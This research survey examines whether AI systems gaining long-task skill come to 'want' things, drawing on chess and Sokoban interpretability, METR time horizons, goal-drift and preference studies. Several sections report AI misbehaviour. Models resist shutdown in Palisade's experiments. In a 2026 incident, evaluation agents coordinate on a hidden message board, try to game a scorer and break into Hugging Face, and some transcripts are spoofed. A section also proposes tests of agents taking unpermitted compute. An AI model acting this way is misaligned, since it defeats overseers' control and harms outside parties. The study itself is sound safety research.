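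Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted its internal activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective was not the cause, because when they ran the search that would have produced the training target for each position, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move.

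Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, saw something similar in a newer Leela network. In one position, a queen move was immediate checkmate, but the network assigned it a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to an overestimate of defensive concerns around one pawn.

These findings weaken any inference that a network containing a planner will do what the planner recommends. But the preference for safety is also a small example of what Soares predicts. Safe play usually went along with winning in the training games, so the network came to favour it, and in unusual positions this preference now keeps the network from winning. The tendency was found within one game, and nothing suggests that it would carry over to another task. Still, it shows that training can leave a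 network with a preference that was not part of its objective, even when the objective is as clear as it is in chess.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Leela copied a search, so the puzzle game Sokoban offers a more direct test of whether training on results produces planning. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, without being given a world model or a search procedure.

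Bush and colleagues counted a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained simple programs to predict two things from the network's internal activity for each square of an 8×8 board: the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both can be known for certain only after the game, but the programs predicted them far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to marked squares.

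The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more open to interpretation. In some levels, the arrows first traced a blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. The plans also improved when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of calculation. The network became able to solve additional levels with this extra time at about the same point in training as the internal plans appeared.

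To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to represent the long route as its plan. The table gives the share of levels in which the player took the long route after edits to the last of the network's three layers.

| What the edit changed | Edits based on the discovered plans | Random edits of similar size |
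|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the earlier layers worked less well for boxes, succeeding 56.2% of the time in the first layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain parts of the network's memory represent movement in particular directions. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and at the marked squares, and extends them towards each other one square at a time. When a segment runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. Erasing the contents of the 59 memory channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding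 of the mechanism to strengthen the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, after which a network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

Good moves alone don't show that a system is planning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a 2026 study of language models that learned a small board game by reinforcement learning, the strongest model wrote out plans several moves deep and then made the best move. But its descriptions of the board were often wrong. In one case it described two O pieces and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares. The paper concludes that this pattern is consistent with the model picking up useful features of the prompt, and not with an internal search based on the real position. Whether a system describes a plan is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is using one.

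### Planning without a standing target

The Sokoban result supports the performance claim within that game. Short-sighted moves often lead to failure in Sokoban, and a network trained to succeed at it developed planning that nobody had designed. Similar pressures could well have similar effects on harder tasks. The result doesn't prove that planning is necessary, even in Sokoban, because another network might succeed without it. Ruoss and colleagues' player, for example, may or may not look ahead internally.

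The result doesn't show whether the Sokoban player has standing targets, because it has only one task. It always tries to get boxes onto marked squares, but a network that can do nothing else can't be tested on whether it would keep that aim when someone wants something different. The network itself supplies the tendency to connect boxes to marks, but part of the goal seems to come from outside, because the network builds its plans backwards from whichever squares the level marks. If the level's designer moves the marks, the plans change too.

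A general system with a planner inside its network could take its whole goal from its instructions, or it could have a fixed goal. Finding the planner isn't enough to determine which. Researchers would also have to find what sets the planner's goal and check whether that goal changes when the instructions do.

### Base models as simulators

The candidate counterexamples so far are all narrow systems. A base model has broad skills and learned them passively, so it is the best existing candidate for a counterexample to the claim that acquiring general skill requires a drive to steer outcomes.

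One participant in the discussion of Soares's post proposed two conditions for calling a model "goal agnostic". Nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of revealing a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The participant thought that most base models came close to meeting both conditions, and that systems trained on rare, distant rewards did not. A base model can still show preferences, but they depend on the prompt. It will continue a determined chemist's notebook with determination, but will abandon the project if the prompt is the diary of someone who always gives up.

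The simulator account of base models holds that to predict text well, a model has to imitate the people who wrote it, so it can produce many characters with different goals while having none of those goals itself. For example, when a model continues the notebook of a chemist who wants an enzyme, it only computes what she would write next. If someone changes the notebook's opening lines, the character's goal changes too.

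Research on prediction-trained networks fits part of this account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown a board, but researchers could read the position of every piece from its internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. It had learned a model of the game without learning to win, because it was trained only to predict legal moves.

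Language models trained on records of skilled play can also play. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that learned to predict text and then to follow instructions, solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles. AlphaZero's policy network, which learned from millions of games against itself, solved 56.1% without search.

One objection is that a system may have to contain a planner to simulate one. A participant in the same discussion conjectured, by analogy with the good regulator theorem, that any simulator of a planner that is as simple as possible contains something with the same structure as a planner. If the chemist in the notebook chooses each experiment by thinking six steps ahead, predicting her choice in an unrecorded situation may require working through those six steps.

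Nobody has proved the conjecture, but the chess results make it more believable. Leela's network learned to predict the results of search, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside it. There is some evidence in language models too. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, represents where a line of text is heading in advance and shapes the words leading there to fit. Haiku had further training after the prediction stage, so it isn't a clean example of a base model, and planning one line is much simpler than planning an enzyme search.

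Even if the conjecture is true, a model can contain a planner without having the planner's goals. A crime novelist may have to work out how to poison a duke and escape, but doing this well doesn't make her want the duke dead. A base model's planner would have to produce the plans of the duke's doctor as well as the poisoner's, depending on whose thoughts come next in the text. The planner is therefore more like a goal-conditioned policy, which takes its goal as an input, than a system with a fixed goal. This also means that whoever writes the prompt can use the planner.

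The effect on the acquisition claim is harder to judge. A defender could say that a model containing a planner has acquired a disposition to steer, which the prompt merely switches on. A critic could say that it has acquired the skill of steering without the disposition. They would agree about how the model behaves when a prompt supplies a goal, so the useful evidence comes from prompts that don't supply one. The defender would have a good case if a base model drifted towards the same outcome from thousands of unrelated openings, and the critic would have one if the outcome depended on the opening.

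### "Not capable enough yet"

Soares also argues that the base model isn't skilled enough to be a counterexample. He wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* partly for people who thought that language models' lack of wants counted against those who had expected agents. In his view, the language models of 2023 lacked wants and also failed at long tasks, as his theory predicts.

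This is a legitimate defence, since a theory about what happens above some level of capability isn't refuted by systems below it. But someone who uses it has to say roughly where that level is, or no system could ever count as evidence against the theory. Christiano therefore asked Soares to name a task that AI systems would not be able to do before they wanted things, and to say at what point he would change his mind. Christiano suspected that the example would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

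A participant who found Soares's view persuasive replied with a test that Soares had proposed earlier, in a discussion about giving machines good values. Developers would train a model only on data up to 1990, or remove everything the AI safety community and its wider circle had written, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the upcoming multimodal models to produce anything like Yudkowsky's proposal that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. That proposal describes a way to find the right values instead of stating them directly. Soares thought that arriving at this idea alone would be at least some evidence of deep and original thought. The participant extended the test to any deep insight. Developers would delete all discussion of the insight from the training data and see whether the model could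 produce it.

The test at least specifies what a surprising success would look like. But far less text exists from before 1990, so a model might fail for lack of data. An idea can also survive in fragments after every document that names it has been deleted. Judges would also have to decide what counts as the same idea. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) suggests a way to make that less subjective. It breaks findings about planning in game-playing networks into separate items, such as whether the network extends plans in both directions and whether it revises a blocked route. Judges could check such items one by one, which is easier than deciding whether a model has had a whole insight.

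A more basic problem is that the test measures only originality, and testing whether originality depends on wanting requires measuring both. Soares himself called it only tangentially a test of the ability he had in mind. If a model passed, people would still have to find out whether it wanted anything. Failure would be consistent with his theory, but also with original thought being hard for reasons unrelated to wants.

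Another defender of Soares's view found the systems of the time unpersuasive for a different reason. The defender argued that they were not yet automating anything that older technology couldn't have automated in principle, and that assembly lines, standard parts and control systems had carried out long tasks for decades without anyone expecting them to want things. This test is stricter and somewhat clearer, because a system would have to do long tasks that no arrangement of fixed routines could do.

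### A forecast about novels

One critic in the discussion asked Soares for falsifiable predictions and also made a forecast. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would be able to write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookstore. The judges could be blinded human readers or language models that agreed with human readers at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI systems could do this, the critic was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it too. Together, these imply a chance of about 60% that a tool-like system would be able to write such a novel by the deadline. The critic also predicted that on the same date MIRI's circle would be offering a new defence of its views.

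No published comparison appears to have settled the forecast. Prediction markets offer only weak hints, because their questions were different. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI* was about whether such a book would make the New York Times best-seller list before the end of 2025, and it resolved to no. But a book can beat half the novels in a shop without selling enough copies to make that list. Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book* lists a related market with a 75% chance that an AI will be able to write a passable novel before 2028, so traders did not consider even that settled.

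The rules would have left room for argument anyway. Suppose human readers preferred the AI's novel in only 20% of comparisons. A model that matched their choices 70% of the time, and chose the AI's novel in every other case, would give the AI a win rate of 50%. The forecast could then have come true only because the model favoured machine-written prose.

The replies focused on the term "tool-like". One participant said that the two sides mainly disagreed about this term, that the critic had not defined it, and that defining it might take several scientific advances. The critic answered that judges could settle a bet between people without a formal definition. The bettors could poll AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things, the critic said, and leave the bet unresolved if the answer wasn't obvious.

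A poll would be of some use, though researchers who already disagree about the theory might well judge the same system differently. A behavioural measure would be harder to dispute. Halfway through the novel, the judges could tell the system to stop and write a cookbook with the same characters. If it did so as readily as it had written the novel, that would be evidence of a supplied target. If it kept finding reasons to return to the unfinished plot, or kept turning the recipes into chapters, that would support Soares's view. The judges would need to repeat the test with many pairs of tasks, since one such result might reflect only a preference for novels.

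## What long-running AI agents show

Soares said in November 2023 that language models showed little want-like behaviour and did not complete long projects. The second claim is now out of date. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks progress using the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times.

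GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, although a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times GPT-4's. The exact figure is unknown because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours.

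A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do two days of any job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when the work is messier. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well.

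But the tasks resemble the ones Soares had in mind. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that finishes such a task gets past setbacks nobody listed for it. Soares can still say that no AI has run a large engineering project of a new kind, so the strongest version of his claim remains untested. But if he is right, the agents of 2026 should show more want-like behaviour than the models of 2023.

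In the behaviourist sense they do, almost by definition, since bringing a long task to its conclusion despite surprises is steering. What matters for the larger dispute is where the targets come from. Suppose an agent on the enzyme project keeps ordering supplies after the company has told it to stop spending. At least three explanations are possible:

- Over-pursuit of the assigned task: the agent is after the enzyme because its brief says so, and it gives the brief too much weight against the later instruction.
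- A habit of seeking high scores: well-stocked projects scored well in training, so the agent orders supplies whenever a situation resembles those projects.
- A standing target: the agent aims at holding resources, and would do so by whatever means worked, under any brief.

A habit can look exactly like a standing target until the familiar means stop working, as with Fabre's wasp.

Where the persistence comes from also affects how easily people can monitor it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 that have to answer without writing out any reasoning reach 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes. The comparison with METR's results is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that models do most of their work on long tasks through text that people can read, which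 Greenblatt was relying on in 2023.

### Whether models use the ability they have

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or able but not trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and score it as

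GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, after measuring them with an instrument whose typical error was 10% of a block's height. They first gave the model a single block and asked only for its height, which showed how accurately it could measure when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated the height of the tower that a builder with that accuracy would choose.

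Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. Four readings of each block would have halved the typical error.

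Adding encouragement such as "really go for it" to the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, so a model's goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait. Goal-directedness was not closely related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

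This counts against a simple rule that more capable models have a stronger drive, at least among models available in early 2025. The experiment excluded reasoning models, because they kept generating the environment's replies themselves, and it measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measurement. A low score could therefore reflect a standing goal of finishing quickly, or just a habit of brief answers. Researchers could test these explanations by making the quick route longer. A model with the goal of finishing quickly would look for another shortcut, while one acting from habit would still take a single measurement.

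*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used similar changes. Its agent performed well when researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected its behaviour, which would be surprising if a firmly held goal controlled it.

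### Keeping a goal and losing it

Soares argues that an agent has to return to its target after each interruption. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language-model agents do this. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. In the main experiment, it was told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to seek profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice when this happened and go back to reducing emissions.

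Arike and colleagues compared the share of money each agent invested in low-emission companies with its share in an undisturbed run. If the share was 60% instead of 80%, the drift score was 0.2. They also scored failures to sell the high-emission holdings left over from the profit-seeking phase.

Longer profit-seeking phases produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of simulated trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after a 64-quarter profit-seeking phase and more than 90,000 tokens of text. It was only slightly slow to sell its old holdings in the hardest conditions.

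Arike and colleagues tested agents that kept chasing profit after they should have stopped. This drift more likely came from the agents copying the pattern of their own earlier replies than from their having come to want profit. When the agents' replies during the profit phase were replaced with the same meaningless sentences, repeated over and over, drift still increased with the number of sentences, even though they contained no goal to adopt. Filler of the same length in a single message had much less effect. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

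If they are right, the apparent new target was a habit, and the more capable agent was better at breaking it. This supports a modest version of Soares's correlation, in which more capable agents tend to be better at holding on to a target, though here the prompt supplied the target.

The results of another experiment are harder to fit into this picture. The prompt simply told agents to maximise profits, while messages from colleagues and investors argued for lower emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave in to these messages almost completely, with drift scores above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a few sentences that told the agents to ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

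Those trained concerns may be lasting goals, since they affected how the models acted in a stock-trading task whose prompt didn't mention them. Or the more capable models may have been quicker to infer what the people around them wanted. Giving the same models unrelated jobs, with nobody pressuring them, would help distinguish between these explanations. A lasting concern about emissions would affect which suppliers a model chose in a catering job, but a tendency to please whoever is writing to it would not.

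### Models that recognise their own text

Once developers turn a base model into an assistant, each word it writes becomes part of its input. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) investigates whether models come to treat their own text differently as a result.

They measured the uncertainty of each prediction as entropy. For a trained version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the median was 0.02 nats when it continued its own answers and 1.74 nats when it read ordinary web text. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely text fragments, while 0.02 means the next fragment is almost certain.

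Web text differs from chat in many ways, so the more informative test had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each of the five was most certain when reading its own answers. The Llama base model showed no such difference among the answers it read. The effect was also absent in trained models of about 2 billion parameters and was largest in those of about 70 billion.

Trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they start writing. The trained Llama was asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and its answers concentrated on far fewer foods than the base model's. The same happened in seven other domains. When the researchers began the reply with a different topic, the trained model's predictions became less certain.

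These findings show that training can change a model that continues all text in the same way into one that treats one stream of text as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as a shift from simulation to enaction. It is a step towards steering, because a system carrying out a plan has to keep its later actions consistent with its earlier ones. But growing less certain after an interruption doesn't show that the model would return to its original plan. A stronger test would start the reply with hockey and check whether the model returned to the sport it would have chosen.

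Even if it did, the target would last for only one reply. Strong habits could also explain much of the certainty, because later training makes some answers far more likely than others. A lasting target would have to appear in replies to unrelated questions. For example, the model might keep bringing conversations about law and gardening back to the same subject.

When the effect appeared in training matters for the acquisition claim. The developers of OLMo-3 released copies of the model from successive stages of training. The effect was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after training on example replies. Training on preferred answers then spread it beyond the assistant's turn in a conversation, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The first two stages use text that the model did not write during training. Passive learning of the right kind was therefore enough to produce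 this early sign of agency, which surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey. They tested models well behind the leading ones on simple questions, so nobody yet knows how the effect behaves in an agent whose own writing alternates with search results and error messages.

### Consistent preferences

A model with a standing target should express the same preferences each time it is asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled many answers.

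They then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking accounts for most of the answers.

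The fit improved as models became larger. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. If the winner of each pair were chosen at random, a quarter of triples would form cycles. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models, and they report some disturbing values. By their calculation, GPT-4o's fitted utilities value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

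Critics of that conclusion can object that a question permitting only "A" or "B" makes a model appear to have a preference even when it would otherwise decline to choose. Asking each question in both orders cancels any leaning towards the first option, but a model that always picked "A" would then register as indifferent, although it had not weighed the outcomes. A model trained on a great deal of human opinion might also give consistent answers by predicting what a typical assistant would say. The largest models' utilities did resemble one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

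The rate of cycles is too low to dismiss as an effect of the format. The larger models rank outcomes consistently across independent conversations, and of the results in this section, this comes closest to a preference that no prompt supplied. But a model could rank outcomes consistently without steering towards them, just as a person may consistently prefer peace to war in a distant country and never do anything about it. Evidence is still lacking on whether an agent working on an unrelated task, such as reorganising a database, goes out of its way to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed a great deal, but say this does not indicate that present models resist such changes.

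### Errors that scatter

If agents had strong targets of their own, their failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by running models many times on the same task and splitting the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three models estimate the temperature at which an enzyme stops working:

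| Errors over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5°C too high | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time 5°C too high, half the time 5°C too low | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| Half the time 7°C too high, half the time 1°C too low | 9 | 16 | 64% |

All three have the same average squared error, but only the first looks like a system aiming at the wrong number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each question by length, the longer half was more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

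Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent with size, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

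Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against strong standing targets in the models they tested. The results are weaker evidence against Soares's theory that a system that doesn't want things will go astray on long tasks, because scattered errors are what that theory predicts.

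The measure can also miss a wrong goal that an agent pursues only some of the time. Suppose an agent does its job in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it skilfully works to win a grader's approval instead. If a bad run counts as an error of 1, the bias squared is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the errors are 90% incoherent even though the agent pursues the same aim in every failed run. Someone would have to read the failed runs to notice the shared aim.

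Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scoring matched what people wanted, and they worry that a badly specified training objective would cause consistent errors in other settings. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance but does not change bias. Averaging 16 attempts would reduce the variance of the third model in the table to 1, and only 10% of the model's error would then be incoherent. A scaffold that checks and combines an agent's work could therefore make the agent's failures both rarer and more consistent.

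### Resistance to being shut down

Palisade Research produced some of the best-known evidence of persistence. It gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and then answered more problems. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI reasoning models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

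In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes resisted, and how often depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions.

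Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting it.

For Gemini, this is good evidence of over-pursuit. The model tried to finish the problems because somebody had set them, and it stopped resisting shutdown when told that something else mattered more. Commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disagreed about whether "ambiguity" was the right word. One thought it more accurate to say that the model recognises that staying on is useful for many goals, but doesn't treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Another saw evidence only of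 narrower reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would keep the model from finishing one particular task.

The commenters' disagreement matters for later models. If models already have a reason to stay on but follow instructions despite it, stronger training on long tasks might lead them to act on that reason instead. But if the reason arises only from the task at hand, people can remove it by ending the task.

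Unclear instructions don't explain every result. Palisade tried a prompt saying that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording generally reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. A habit of finishing problem sets, learned where finished sets earned high scores, could persist despite such an instruction, and so could a standing aim of staying switched on.

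A test that left the model with nothing to finish would separate these explanations. If the model resisted a shutdown announced after the last problem, with no further work expected, neither the assigned task nor a habit of finishing sets would explain the resistance. A model that resisted during every kind of unfinished task but never afterwards would have a general drive to complete things, but no wish to survive for its own sake. A researcher defending Palisade's work has said that something like this completion drive explains much of the behaviour, rather than an overall survival motive.

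*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. It argues that, for twelve of the thirteen models, most of Schlatter and colleagues' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that future systems will sometimes resist shutdown from the claim that they will resist when the result would be catastrophic. A model that interferes with a shutdown to answer a few more simple problems gives little information about the second claim, because almost nothing was at stake and the model may not have taken the shutdown seriously.

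### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. They persisted for days, in circumstances no experimenter had designed. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had motivated the agents, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

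About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then spent days working together to try to get its scorer to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

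The agents were clearly steering, since they overcame many kinds of obstacle while pursuing one kind of outcome, without daily reminders of their goal. This behavior is much closer to Soares's account than anything the models of 2023 did.

One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents had pursued their assignment too hard. On this view, communicating, hiding information and influencing whoever evaluates it may all be useful to a system that tries very hard to complete its task.

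The agents' focus on the scorer makes over-pursuit a less convincing explanation. An agent that cared about the assigned problems would have little reason to spend days getting credit for a cheat that left them unsolved. Caring about the score explains this behavior better, and Christiano had expected broad training to produce a motive like that. But the agents may not have clearly distinguished the task from the score. If they understood the assignment as getting the evaluation to record a success, attacking the scorer was still over-pursuit of the assignment.

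About 500 of the agents did not join the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part. If all the agents ran on the same model, the messages each had read must have greatly affected whether it joined, because a strong, persistent goal in the model would presumably have led nearly all of them to join. However, some of those that stayed out may never have had anything useful to do in the attack.

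Earlier training could provide better evidence than the incident itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the behaviour. If similar cheats had earned high scores in training, habit would be the natural explanation for how the attack began. That explanation would still have to account for days of new methods in an unfamiliar setting, which go well beyond repeating what worked before.

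The agents' words are an uncertain guide to their motives. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone supervising agents by reading their reasoning therefore has to check that it is genuine as well as honest.

The reason for an agent's actions can also be unclear. It may exceed its authority because the task seems to require it, because doing so has worked before, or because it has a goal outside the task.

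### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Watching an agent do one job can rarely decide among these explanations, because helping the task usually raises the score too. Researchers would have to pull the two apart. Suppose they give an agent many unrelated jobs and, in each, a chance to take more computing time than it has permission to use. They arrange that the extra time sometimes helps with the job, sometimes raises the score, sometimes does both and sometimes does neither, and they make sure the agent knows which. An agent that stays within its permission never takes the time. The others would differ as follows:

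| What the extra computing time does | Over-pursuit of the task | Score-seeking | Standing target of gaining computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the task and raises the score | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Helps the task only | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Raises the score only | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Does neither | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |

The jobs need to be unrelated, because an agent that took the time in every programming job and no others might only have a habit from programming. The researchers would also have to block the usual way of getting the time in some of the jobs, because an agent with a target would look for another way. The same applies to score-seeking. If an agent found new ways to raise its score in every kind of job, a high score would itself be a standing target, which is a more serious problem than a habit.

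The experiment depends on the agent behaving as it would outside a test. The agent would probably have to do each job from the beginning, because Asvin G. and Lindsey's results suggest that a trained model can respond differently to a history it did not write. Researchers could save money by writing the first half of each job themselves and letting the agent take over at the moment of choice, but this could spoil the comparison. Testing whether the agent still seeks more computing time four months into an enzyme search would therefore probably take four months.
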